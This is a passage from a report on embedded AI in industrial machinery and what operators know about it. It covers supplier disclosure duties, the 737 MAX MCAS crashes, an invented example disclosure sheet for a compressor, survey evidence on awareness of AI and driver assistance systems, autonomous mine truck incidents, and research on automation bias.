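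Suppliers also release updates on their own schedule, which may not match the employer's training schedule. The person who approves an update may work in IT and see it as a security patch. If the supplier bundles the patch with a new model, the plant has to choose between leaving a known security hole open and running a detector that its operators no longer understand. A supplier could avoid this by letting customers patch the software and keep the old model until the plant has briefed every shift.

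CISA recommends updating models regularly and monitoring for model changes that affect safety or performance. Monitoring is sensible, but it leaves plant staff to discover changes that the supplier could have told them about.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The software involved, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was fixed logic written by engineers, not AI. The case is relevant here because investigators have traced why the pilots who had to cope with the software did not know it existed.

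The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and they sit higher and farther forward. According to the US aviation regulator, FAA (2020), the engines made the control column feel lighter near a stall than the regulations allow. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It activated when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor measured a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If the pilots corrected the movement with their electric trim switches and the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

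According to KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, MCAS was also meant to make the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training (*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 2019). Each activation could at first move the stabilizer by 0.6°. After flight tests, Boeing raised this to 2.5°, out of a physical maximum of 4.2° nose-down, so two uncorrected activations could reach that limit. Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff and revised a system description but did not update the stabilizer's safety assessment, so the FAA's flight-control specialists may never have learned of the change.

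From March 2016, Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the crew manual and the table of differences from the older model. It reasoned that MCAS worked automatically in the background, that pilots would not normally encounter it, and that an existing procedure covered any failure. A regulation also keeps material out of the manual if it is not directly related to airworthiness or not under the crew's control. The FAA agreed, though nobody recorded the reasoning in formal minutes. According to KNKT, the discussions did not address the failure that later occurred.

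Two things pilots knew from the older 737 were also no longer true on the MAX. Pulling back on the column used to interrupt electric nose-down trim, but Boeing had disabled this while MCAS was acting. The older aircraft displayed an "AOA DISAGREE" message when the readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors differed. Boeing had meant this message to be standard on the MAX, but it worked only if the airline had bought an optional indicator.

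On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air engineer in Denpasar fitted a replacement sensor that read about 21° too high. On the next flight, MCAS acted 12 times before the crew used the cutout switches to cut electric power to the stabilizer, 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the trouble began. A third pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening and helped them, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The captain logged several warnings afterwards but not the use of the switches, and the next crew did not learn of the one remedy that had worked.

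That crew took off from Jakarta the following morning as Lion Air flight 610. The stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, started at lift-off, and the displays on the two sides showed different speeds and altitudes. The pilots began a checklist for unreliable airspeed but did not finish it. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept correcting it, then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much trim the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed too little, the pull on the column reached 46 kg, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

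Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a stabilizer movement caused by MCAS and promptly trim it out. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigators at the NTSB, describes how Boeing tested this. In the simulator, Boeing moved the stabilizer as MCAS would but did not simulate a false sensor reading, so the test pilots had no stick shaker and no conflicting displays. The Lion Air captain did pull back within two seconds of the first activation, but the trimming afterwards did not match Boeing's assumption. KNKT concluded that knowledge of MCAS would have improved the crew's chances. The crew on the previous flight had managed without knowing about MCAS, but they needed an extra pilot and nearly four minutes.

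Within ten days of the crash, Boeing and the FAA issued instructions for dealing with a false sensor reading. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that regulators around the world, including Ethiopia's, ordered airlines to pass on written instructions but did not require formal training. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 just after take-off. This crew did discuss and use the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim, and they could not turn the manual trim wheel. In simulator trials, investigators found that the wheel would not move above 220 knots with the stabilizer 2.5° or more out of position, according to Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*. The crew switched the electric trim back on, MCAS acted again, and the aircraft dived, killing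 all 157 people on board.

Investigators disagree about whether the pilots could have saved flight 302. *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, reports that the Ethiopian investigation concluded recovery was not achievable without an applicable procedure or appropriate training. The NTSB, quoted by Aviation Week, commented that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. Even if the NTSB is right, a written notice had not prepared this crew to recover in the time they had.

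The changes covered software, alerts, procedures and training as well as the manuals. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5°. It acts only once per high reading, and its movement of the stabilizer is limited so that pilots keep enough control using the column alone. The message that tells pilots the sensors disagree is now standard. Boeing wrote or revised eight procedures, and US airline pilots had to complete special training before flying the MAX again. The FAA also required that the aircraft remain safe to fly after any foreseeable stabilizer failure, regardless of how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

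Much of this applies to embedded AI. Someone has to deal with a load-balancing model when it fails, so "it runs in the background" is just as weak a reason to leave it out of a machine manual, however tempting. If a machine maker's risk assessment relies on the operator to step in, the operator needs to know what they may have to counteract. Flight 302 also suggests that disclosure is a poor substitute for a design that tolerates one bad sensor.

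Learned models are harder to disclose than MCAS, whose rule can be stated almost completely in one paragraph. Nobody can write out a neural network's rule that way, so the supplier has to describe the conditions the network was tested in and the errors it made. Pump operators usually have more time to react than pilots do just after take-off, but they rarely have simulators, and a pump failure seldom leads to a year-long investigation.

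### What the joint guidance tells buyers to demand

Under the joint guidance of December 2025, owners of critical infrastructure should get much of this information from suppliers before something goes wrong. CISA recommends contracts that require suppliers to give explicit details of AI features and what they do. For the pump, the employer should then at least learn that the detector exists and does not stop the motor. The employer would learn about the low-speed weakness only if the contract also required test results for each operating condition.

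A software bill of materials (SBOM), the second demand, lists the components in a piece of software. It could show that the pump's control box contains a program for running neural networks, even if no brochure mentions AI. But CISA notes that the minimum contents of an SBOM are the same for AI as for any other software, so although the list is good evidence that a product contains AI, operators can learn almost nothing from it about the AI's limits. The agencies also want suppliers to explain where their models come from and where they run, and they cite G7 work on additional SBOM entries for AI.

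CISA also expects an AI supplier to tell customers if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately. This comes closest to what the 737 crews needed, but "improper" is vague. Every detector misses some faults, so a supplier could report constantly or never and still claim to have complied. A buyer would do better to set numbers, for example by requiring notice whenever the share of faults caught falls below 80 per cent in any listed operating condition, or whenever an update changes an error rate by more than a fifth. CISA's list of supplier demands does not include notice of ordinary updates, and the threshold change above would not clearly count as improper advice. The contract should also name someone at the plant who will brief the shifts, or the notice may get no further than the purchasing manager.

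The last of these demands is control over when AI features are on or off. This control is worth little if the pump will not run without the detector, so the buyer has to ask what still works when the detector is off. A supplier also has good grounds to refuse if the feature is a safety function, since a forklift driver, for example, should not be able to switch off protective braking just because it is annoying.

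CISA also suggests asking whether the product can work on site without a constant connection to the supplier. Working this way would give the plant more control over when updates arrive.

All of this is voluntary, and it assumes a buyer whom the supplier wants to please. The named contributors to the guidance include BP and several large technology and security companies. BP can probably negotiate a special clause, but a joinery workshop that buys one compressor gets the standard terms. If answering the workshop's questions would take €5,000 of an engineer's and a lawyer's time, and the supplier makes €4,000 on the sale, the supplier would probably rather lose the customer. If it instead spends €20,000 on one good disclosure and sells 2,000 compressors, the cost is €10 each. Small buyers therefore have a better chance of getting a standard document than individual terms, especially if a trade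 association or an insurer asks on behalf of all of them. Statutory information duties, which a later chapter covers, matter most to buyers who cannot negotiate.

Confidentiality is a stronger objection to some demands than to others. A supplier can reasonably protect its training data, model design and customers' names, and may worry that a published SBOM would help attackers find a vulnerable component. It could show these to the buyer under a non-disclosure agreement, but the agreement has to exclude the AI's limits and known errors. Otherwise, the plant's engineer could know about the low-speed weakness but be forbidden to tell the night shift.

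### A one-page disclosure for a compressor

The following page is for the person standing next to a 75 kW air compressor. The compressor and all the figures are made up.

| AC-75 compressor | AI monitoring and pressure control, version 2.2 |
|---|---|
| What the AI does | Warns of main-bearing wear. Sets the target pressure between 6.5 and 7.5 bar to save power. |
| What it does not do | It does not stop the compressor. A temperature switch and a pressure relief valve protect against overheating and overpressure. Neither uses AI. |
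| Operating limits | We tested it at room temperatures of 5 to 40°C, with AC-grade oil and our own sensors. We have not tested it with other oils, other sensors or other makes of bearing. |
| Known errors | In a one-year test on 200 compressors, it caught 46 of 50 bearing faults. Below 40% load it caught only 2 of 5. About 1 warning in 4 was a real fault. No warning does not mean that the bearing is sound. |
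| Signs of failure | The wear score stays exactly the same for an hour while the compressor runs. Warnings come in a run after a sensor change. The target pressure keeps swinging. You hear grinding or smell hot oil and there is no warning. |
| Fallback | Turn the panel switch to AI OFF. The compressor will hold 7 bar and use more power. Bearing warnings will stop, so check the bearing temperature by hand every four hours. |
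| Update history | 2.2 (14 September 2026): higher warning threshold. Real warnings rose from 1 in 7 to 1 in 4, but missed faults rose from 2 in 50 to 4 in 50. Take each warning more seriously, and do not skip hand checks. 2.1 (3 March 2026): first version. The AI does not learn between updates. |
| Site to fill in | Who may switch the AI off without asking. Whom to call afterwards. |

The page does not disclose the model's design, the training data or the plants the data came from. It gives the low-load result as counts because five faults are too few for a reliable percentage. A supplier might want to remove the result because the sample is so small, but an operator who runs the compressor at 30 per cent load all weekend would want to know that the model missed three of the five faults.

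The employer fills in the last row because the supplier cannot decide who has authority on a shift. At Yokkaichi, operators who were able to stop the AI still telephoned to ask whether they were allowed to.

The page can go out of date, like any manual, so the compressor's screen should show which model version is running. An operator who sees "2.3" on the screen and "2.2" on the page then knows that the model has changed and that the page does not yet cover the change.

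## What operators know about the AI they use

Hardly anyone has measured what operators know about embedded AI. The closest figures come from managers, German employees in all kinds of jobs, and car drivers. The best evidence on whether operators know what a machine is doing at a given moment comes from a handful of mine accident reports.

### Whether they know it is there

The best-known figure on hidden AI use comes from a survey of 1,741 managers in spring 2022, before ChatGPT. *Achieving Individual — and Organizational — Value With AI* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2022), a joint report by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group, found that 66 per cent said they personally used AI in their jobs either "not at all" (28 per cent) or "a minimal amount" (38 per cent). When the researchers gave this group specific examples of business products that contain AI, 43 per cent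 of the group reported using such products regularly or sometimes. The report concludes that many people use AI without knowing it.

That may be true, but the figures are weaker evidence for it than they seem. The people who reported use after the prompt made up about 28 per cent of the whole sample (43 per cent of 66 per cent), which is fewer than had answered "a minimal amount". In principle, they could all have come from that group, and the survey would then have found no unaware users, because someone can make minimal use of AI and sometimes open a product that contains it. The products were also things like customer-management software, which is very different from industrial equipment such as a pump.

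DGUV, the umbrella association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, had a polling firm ask 2,018 working people in February and March 2025 whether their companies used AI-supported machines and vehicles (*KI in der Arbeitswelt*, 2025).

| | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 11% | 78% | 10% |
| Manufacturing | 17% | 67% | 16% |
| Transport and storage | 18% | 72% | 11% |
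| Companies with fewer than 10 staff | 3% | 95% | 2% |
| Companies with more than 500 staff | 17% | 68% | 15% |

In manufacturing, almost as many people did not know whether their company used AI as said it did. Even more may have been unaware of some of it, because people could report only the AI they knew about and the pollsters did not inspect any machines. But operators may know more about the machines they use than these answers suggest, because the question covered the whole company. A machinist may know every machine in his own hall without knowing whether the forklifts in the warehouse use AI.

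A larger German survey, of about 9,800 employees in 2024, asked how often people work with AI that does particular tasks. *Nutzung von KI in der Arbeitswelt und Auswirkungen auf die Weiterbildung* (Baum and Dorau, 2025) reports that 5 per cent said they always or often work with AI programs that make diagnoses or detect faults on their own, 18 per cent sometimes or rarely, and 77 per cent never. For robots that work hand in hand with people, 90 per cent answered "never". Naming the task probably helps people remember, but the question still asked about "AI-supported" programs, so respondents had to know whether a program used AI. It would be better to ask "Does anything on your machine warn you of a fault before it happens?" and have an engineer find out what produces the warning.

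The same survey found that more than 60 per cent of German employees use AI at work, mostly without any formal introduction by the employer, and ZEW's *Employees Use AI* attributes much of this to ChatGPT and similar tools. By contrast, the employer buys embedded AI, perhaps unknowingly, and the employee does not choose it. High figures for AI use at work are therefore very weak evidence about embedded AI. Baum and Dorau also report lower use in production, logistics and construction jobs.

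Newer international data may eventually help. In 2026, the OECD surveyed more than 22,000 workers in 13 countries, with wider coverage than its 2022 round on manufacturing and finance. However, *The employment impact of AI*, a brief from the new round, is about jobs and hiring.

The evidence for embedded AI on the plant floor is one anecdote. A cybersecurity commentator in the trade press recalls working with equipment, such as variable-frequency drives, in which AI features were active without the teams' knowledge. These drives control a motor's speed by varying the frequency of its power supply. The commentator does not give the make of drive, the number of teams or what the features did. The account is believable because a drive is the kind of equipment people install and forget, but it can't support an estimate of how often this happens.

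### Why trust is a poor substitute

DGUV also asked whether people trust autonomous or AI-controlled machines and vehicles. Of the respondents, 42 per cent mostly or fully did, 40 per cent did not, and 18 per cent felt unable to say. Trust was higher in manufacturing, at 56 per cent against 32, and among people under 35.

These numbers are a poor measure of understanding. Of the respondents, 78 per cent had said that their company has no such machines, so most were giving an opinion about machines in general. Even when people are asked about a particular machine, their trust depends on how good the machine is as well as on what they know. An operator who has learned that the compressor's bearing warning misses most faults at low load should trust it less at low load, but would give the same answer in a poll as a colleague who dislikes computers.

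One survey of car drivers measured both their knowledge of driver-assistance systems and their trust in them. For *Mapping Comprehension of ADAS across Different Road Users* (2023), Mason, Carney and colleagues questioned 2,529 US adults about adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and slows the car to hold a gap behind the vehicle ahead, and lane keeping assistance, which helps keep the car in its lane. The quarter of respondents with the best knowledge scores and the quarter with the worst rated their own knowledge about equally, but the high scorers trusted the systems less. Respondents with weak knowledge and high confidence reported using the systems most often.

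Use without correction may explain that last result. Motorway trips, like the forklift driver's ordinary trips, build confidence but include few of the situations where the system fails. If so, employers can't count on years of experience to teach operators an AI's limits, and asking operators whether they feel well informed is nearly useless.

### Function and limits in process plants

There are very few good measurements of how well operators of refineries and chemical plants understand advanced process control, although they have worked with it for decades. Most of these controllers use model predictive control, which is older automation and often involves no machine learning, but as at Yokkaichi, operators cannot tell from the valve positions why the software moved the valves.

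Suppose such a controller holds a column's temperature and pressure with a steam valve and a cooling valve. A technician needs to work on the cooling valve, so the operator stops the controller from using it. The controller recalculates with only the steam valve and starts to move it in ways the operator has not seen before. An operator who knows only the controller's function ("it keeps the column on target") cannot tell whether this is exactly right or a bad response to an unusual situation.

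Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002), in *The MPC elucidator*, analysed how operators reason about model predictive controllers and designed a decision support system to help them. Such a study shows designers what to put on a screen, but it does not measure how many operators understand the controller, or how well.

Practitioners have offered impressions in place of firmer evidence. An engineer quoted in Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC* says that operators quickly lose their feel for how far to move a valve once the controller is out of service. The engineer adds that these controllers aren't designed for abnormal situations, so operators still need to know the process.

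Plants record how often operators switch a controller off, but *Switching off*, in The Chemical Engineer, explains why this is an ambiguous measure of what operators understand. The controller may have been doing the right thing, so the operator needs training. Or the operator may have been right because the model was wrong, incomplete or missing know-how about which limits matter most. The article advises engineers to ask several shift operators during design how they run the unit by hand. Asking operators would also improve embedded models, although the developer of a mass-produced compressor will rarely meet anyone who runs one.

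### What drivers know about driver assistance

The most detailed measurement of this kind comes from cars. Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,466 US drivers in August and September 2025 for *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. They used 28 true-or-false statements, 16 about adaptive cruise control and 12 about lane centering, which steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of the lane. The statements included a false one, that adaptive cruise control brakes with full power when a frontal crash is imminent, and a true one, that sun glare may affect lane centering.

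Among the 2,267 people who had bought their main car in the past five years, the average score was about 65 per cent for cruise control and 67 per cent for lane centering. Somebody who knows nothing and guesses would get 50. If a driver knows the answer to a share $k$ of the statements and guesses the rest,

$$0.65 = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = 0.30$$

Under this simple model, drivers knew the answers to about three in ten questions. The model doesn't account for false beliefs, which push a score below what guessing would give, so drivers probably knew more, and also held more false beliefs, than this estimate implies.

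The drivers also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 3. Their average rating was between 62 and 65 per cent of the maximum for both systems. These percentages can't be compared directly with the drivers' scores, though they look similar, because 67 per cent on the confidence scale corresponds to "moderate confidence" in every answer. On average, the drivers were moderately confident and scored about 16 points better than chance.

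Buyers were more often unsure about the limits of adaptive cruise control than about whether their car had it. Eight per cent of new-car buyers and 12 per cent of used-car buyers were unsure whether they had the system. Of those who had it, 31 per cent did not know whether it worked in stop-and-go traffic, a basic fact about where it can be used. Yet 79 per cent agreed that they could trust it. Fewer than one buyer in six recalled hearing from the seller about the system's operating conditions or about when it might not work as expected.

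The figures on whether drivers know a system is present are almost certainly too favourable. The survey included only people who reported recently driving a car with one of these systems, which excluded anyone who had one without knowing it. The researchers then removed 254 people who said they were unfamiliar with all of the systems. Mason and colleagues also mention a Dutch survey of more than 1,300 drivers, in which 65 to 83 per cent of those whose cars had driver assistance were unaware of it. The gap between 10 per cent and 70 per cent is a good reason to distrust any survey of embedded AI that recruits only people who already know they have it.

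Claims Journal (2018) reported that nearly 80 per cent of drivers with blind-spot monitoring did not know its limitations, or wrongly believed it could accurately detect very fast vehicles, bicycles or pedestrians.

Industrial operators may well understand what their AI does better than drivers do, because they often get site training, work with the same machine every day and have colleagues to ask. But they are likely to be less aware that the AI is there. A car buyer has a button for cruise control and probably a brochure that praises it, while a model that monitors bearings may have neither. The drivers' results are the best available warning that operators may not know the AI's limits. In the 2023 survey, even people with weak knowledge tended to understand the basics of what cruise control does, but the groups differed in what they knew about where it stops working.

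### Current state: autonomous trucks in Western Australia

A person can understand how a machine generally works and still misjudge what it will do in the next few seconds. Mines offer the clearest cases because driverless haul trucks share roads with human-driven vehicles. The incident reports do not establish whether machine learning influenced the trucks' behaviour, so they are evidence about autonomous machinery rather than embedded AI specifically.

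*Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from the state regulator WorkSafe WA, describes a 2014 collision between an autonomous truck and a water cart at an open pit mine in Western Australia. During a night shift, a control room operator directed the truck to turn right at an intersection and drive a loop to reach an excavator's bucket. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. The driver of the water cart, coming the other way, did not know that the truck would turn, saw it too late and tried to swerve. The truck detected the cart, but at about 40 km/h it could not avoid the collision. The driver escaped with minor injuries.

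The water cart had a display that let the driver monitor the autonomous truck's path, but the driver was still not fully aware of where the truck was going. At 40 km/h a vehicle covers 11 metres a second. If the cart was heading towards the truck at the same speed, a gap of 100 metres would have closed in four and a half seconds, during which the driver also had to watch a dark road. The display was of little use to a driver who had no reason to look at it at that moment. A painted junction or a sign would have given the driver a reason. WorkSafe WA lists the missing markings among the direct causes, and poor change management for planning and assigning roads among the contributory ones.

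WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes a second case, in which two autonomous trucks stopped, as they were supposed to, after a communications trailer failed and network coverage shrank. The mine sent two operators to recover them by hand. As the operators tried to board, both trucks unexpectedly drove forward. Nobody was hurt. From the ground, a truck waiting for its signal to return looks the same as one that somebody has disabled, but the waiting truck can move while a person is climbing aboard.

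Operators sometimes don't know the conditions around the machine. *BHP blames heavy rains for autonomous trucks crash* reports that two autonomous trucks lost traction and collided after heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar mine on 16 March 2019, one travelling at 14 km/h and the other, loaded, at 27 km/h. Western Australia's 2015 code of practice contained only a general statement about suspending work in bad weather, according to Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub*. The regulator, quoted by Fully Loaded, stressed that people supervise these systems from control rooms on site and in Perth, and that it is critical to verify local conditions. A supervisor in Perth, more than a thousand kilometres away, can't feel the wheels slip as a driver in the cab would, and has to learn of it from a sensor or a phone call.

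We can't calculate a rate from these incidents, because nobody files a report when a driver checks the display and gives way. But they suggest that awareness of the current state depends as much on road markings, radio calls and procedures as on training.

### Does an operator need to know that it is AI?

Some people would drop the presence of AI from the list of things an operator needs to know. Ransbotham and colleagues themselves ask whether it matters that people don't know a product contains AI. On this view, an operator needs to know how the compressor behaves and when it fails, but only engineers need to know whether an engineer wrote the rule or a computer fitted it to data.

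There is a lot to be said for that. The word "AI" is too vague to tell an operator much. It may also mislead: an operator who hears that the compressor has AI could assume that it learns from his corrections, when it doesn't learn at all between updates. The 737 MAX pilots lacked a description of what MCAS did, and a label about the technology would not have supplied one. Some protections also work whatever the user knows. Mason and colleagues cite crash studies that found significant safety benefits from collision warning and avoidance systems without taking drivers' awareness into account. (Those studies averaged over drivers who knew and drivers who did not, so they leave open whether the first group benefited more.)

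The way a system is named and described can make drivers overconfident. Automotive Fleet describes an experiment by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety in which 90 people drove the same car. Half were told that its assistance system was called "AutonoDrive" and got upbeat training about its capabilities. The others were told it was called "DriveAssist" and got training that stressed its limits and their own responsibility. The first group came away more confident, and in some cases overconfident. Because both the name and the training differed between the groups, the experiment can't separate their effects.

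The best argument for telling operators that a warning comes from a learned model is that it can help them notice failures nobody has listed. If a compressor's bearing warning came from a fixed rule, such as an alarm whenever vibration exceeds 7 mm/s, an operator could check it with a hand-held meter, and a new brand of oil would not change the rule. A learned model may respond to the new oil in a way that its developer never tested and so could not document. An operator who knows that the model was trained on examples has a reason to be suspicious whenever something about the machine changes, whether or not the documentation mentions it. Without that knowledge, the operator won't think to ask what the examples were or to mention the model in a fault report, and the developer may never hear of the failure.

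Systems with fixed rules can also fail in ways nobody listed, as MCAS did, so learned systems differ only in degree, but the difference seems large enough to justify a few words on a screen. If operators can be told only how a system behaves and what its limits are, or that it uses AI, they should clearly be told the former. If there is room for both, the label should be more specific than "AI". "Learned from examples, does not learn in use" takes up little more room and helps the operator know what to be suspicious of.

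An experiment could largely settle whether knowing that a warning comes from a trained model changes what operators do. Researchers would give two groups of operators the same page of known failures, but tell only one group about the model. They would then simulate a failure that is not on the page, such as a detector that gives no warning after an oil change, and record who checks the bearing by hand. If both groups check equally often, telling operators about the model has no practical effect.

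### A ten-minute test

A plant could measure all four parts of operator awareness with eleven questions. These are for the invented AC-75 compressor from the previous chapter, whose disclosure page supplies most of the answers:

| Part | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | 1. What decides when the bearing warning comes on? (open question) | A trained model, or "AI" |
| Presence | 2. Which of these work by a model trained on examples: bearing warning, target pressure, temperature switch, relief valve? | The first two |
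| Function | 3. The compressor stops by itself when the bearing warning comes on. | False |
| Function | 4. The AI can change the target pressure without asking you. | True |
| Function | 5. The temperature switch still protects the compressor when the AI is off. | True |
| Limits | 6. The AI catches bearing faults as well at 30% load as at full load. | False |
| Limits | 7. Most bearing warnings turn out to be real faults. | False |
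| Limits | 8. A run of warnings after a sensor change may be false. | True |
| Current state | 9. Is the AI on or off at this moment? | Check the panel |
| Current state | 10. What target pressure is it holding? | Check the log, within 0.1 bar |
| Current state | 11. Has the software version changed since your last shift? | Check the update record |

Question 1 must appear on its own page before the test mentions AI, and operators must not go back to it. An operator who misses question 1 but gets question 2 right may have needed the prompt, which is the effect the managers' survey was meant to measure. The temperature switch and the relief valve are included to identify operators who tick everything. An operator can take the presence questions only once per machine, because question 2 reveals what question 1 is testing.

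Questions 3 to 8 should include a "don't know" option, and operators should mark every other answer "sure" or "unsure". The plant should count wrong answers marked "sure" separately, since an operator who is unsure will probably ask someone.

A supervisor asks questions 9 to 11 at the machine, with the operator's back to the panel, at three moments during ordinary shifts, but never during a start-up or an alarm. These moments are unannounced because an operator who expects the questions will look at the screen first. A supervisor can't do this with a forklift driver in motion, but could ask at the end of a trip whether the truck had braked by itself and compare the answer with the truck's log.

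The four scores should stay separate, because an operator with full marks for function and none for limits, roughly the pattern among drivers, would look average on a combined score. Results from small groups also need careful reading. If 13 of 20 operators (65 per cent) get a true-or-false question right, that may not show knowledge, since 20 people guessing at random would do at least as well about 13 per cent of the time. A plant with few operators learns more from the questions that nearly everyone gets wrong. If 18 of 20 believe that the bearing warning works just as well at 30 per cent load, the plant should rewrite the page or change the screen before sending anyone on a course.

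## When operators trust the AI too much or too little

An operator could answer all eleven questions in that test correctly and still not walk over to check the compressor. How operators use a system depends on what they know about it, how it has behaved so far, how much other work they have, and how long ago they last did the job themselves.

### Four processes that are easy to confuse

| Process | Cause | What a plant could observe |
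|---|---|---|
| Complacency: checking less than the system's reliability warrants | A long run of correct operation, with other work competing for attention | Fewer hand checks and fewer looks at trend screens, even on days when nothing goes wrong |
| Automation bias: following wrong advice, or missing a problem the automation did not report | The operator uses the AI's output in place of other evidence | The operator enters a wrong set point, or misses a fault, while a gauge shows the problem |
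| Disuse: ignoring or switching off automation that would help | Repeated false alarms | Operators acknowledge alarms within a second or two and do not look at the pump |
| Skill loss | Too little practice at a task the AI has taken over | Slower or rougher manual control in a simulator than the same person managed a year earlier |

An operator who has stopped reading a temperature gauge is complacent whether or not the AI makes a mistake. Automation bias shows only when the AI is wrong, and it can affect an operator who does read the gauge. If the gauge reads ten degrees above the limit and the AI wrongly reports no problem, the operator may decide that the gauge is faulty. Skill loss doesn't depend on trust, because even an operator who distrusts the AI and watches it constantly gets no practice at the task.

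Correcting too little trust in the AI can lead to too much. Engineers can reduce false alarms by setting separate thresholds for each operating mode, or by adding time delays so that normal fluctuations don't set off an alarm repeatedly ("chattering"). *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* describes both methods, among others. With fewer false alarms, operators have less reason to ignore the AI's warnings, but also less reason to keep checking the equipment themselves.

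### Taking over from automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which tend to be the hard ones. They also expect the operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. But people's attention fades within about half an hour when they watch something that rarely changes. When they do take over, something is usually wrong with the plant, so they need more skill than usual even though the automation has left them with less practice.

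Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they gained from years of manual work, and that their successors cannot be expected to have those skills. The manual fallback at Yokkaichi has this weakness.

In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had participants make navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that gives advice from built-in rules, at levels ranging from full manual control to full automation. After the system failed, people who had worked with more automation took longer to decide, and they had understood the situation less well. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working with information to passively receiving it. Researchers call the difficulty of resuming control after such a change the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

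Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments and ranked their conditions by degree of automation. The degree rises when automation moves from gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions, or when it does more of the work within any of those stages. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. These losses were most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions.

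In embedded AI, that boundary separates a detector that reports a fault from a model that recommends a temperature, such as 182°C. A system that only recommends settings may therefore carry much of the risk of one that applies them automatically.

How far this pattern applies in a real plant is uncertain. Replying to a researcher who defended such predictions, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experimental data can predict performance in a reasonably complex system. They argue that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, so results from simple tasks do not scale up. This is a good reason to look at experiments in control rooms, even simulated ones.

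### A simulated formaldehyde plant

The experimental evidence closest to embedded AI comes from a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Researchers in Turin, Dublin and elsewhere have published several papers on it, but the papers draw on the same experiment, so their agreement does not count as replication.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, recruited 92 people, divided them into four groups of 23 and analysed data from 87 of them. The first group had an ordinary alarm list and paper procedures. The second also had paper procedures, but its alarms were prioritised and the less important ones filtered out. The third also had prioritised alarms but read its procedures on a screen. The fourth had everything the third had, plus advice from an AI.

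The AI combined a probabilistic model, which the researchers built from the plant's physical equations, with a reinforcement-learning agent. The model identified the fault and chose the steps to take, and the agent then calculated exact settings. When the nitrogen flow to a methanol tank failed, for example, the model gave a range of 4 to 7 m³/h and the agent gave 5.6. If the agent's number fell outside the model's range, participants saw only the range. They read the advice in a box on the support screen, where a button blinked whenever the advice changed, but they still had to make every adjustment themselves.

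Each participant worked through three faults, in sessions of 15 to 18 minutes. In the easiest, automatic pressure control on the tank failed, and the participant had to set the nitrogen by hand. In the next, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to switch to a backup that took two minutes to start and slow a pump in the meantime. The hardest was a cooling fault that nobody could repair from the control room. The participant had to keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute, during a flood of alarms, while a field worker was supposed to be fixing the fault.

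In the two easier scenarios, the group with the AI reacted and recovered much faster than the group with only on-screen procedures. They also had fewer alarms. In the nitrogen-supply scenario, their settings were more accurate and the consequences less severe. But their failure rate was not significantly lower in any of the three scenarios. During the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that they acknowledged more alarms.

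Some of the gain in speed came from earlier warning, because the researchers measured reaction time from the moment the fault began and the AI could report a fault before any alarm sounded. Earlier warning is a real benefit, which embedded fault detectors are also meant to provide, but it does not show that people made better decisions once they knew about the fault.

Prioritised alarms, which involve no AI, produced the only statistically significant fall in failures. In the reactor scenario, the group with prioritised alarms failed less often than the group with the ordinary list (p = 0.034). Even this result is uncertain, because the researchers compared those two groups in about 30 tests, and one or two would probably fall below 0.05 by chance.

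### Less awareness, and perhaps less effort

In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) compared 25 people who had the AI with 23 who did not. They measured situation awareness during each scenario by asking participants about the current state of the plant, what would happen next and how complex the situation was. After each scenario, participants rated their own awareness in a questionnaire.

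The AI group scored significantly lower on the live questions, but its self-ratings did not differ significantly from the other group's. Participants in the AI group may not have noticed that they were following the process less well. If so, an employer who asks operators whether they feel in control will miss the problem, much as asking drivers how confident they are does not reveal their lack of knowledge. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the AI group relied too much on the AI, while those who had to work through the procedures gained a better understanding by doing so.

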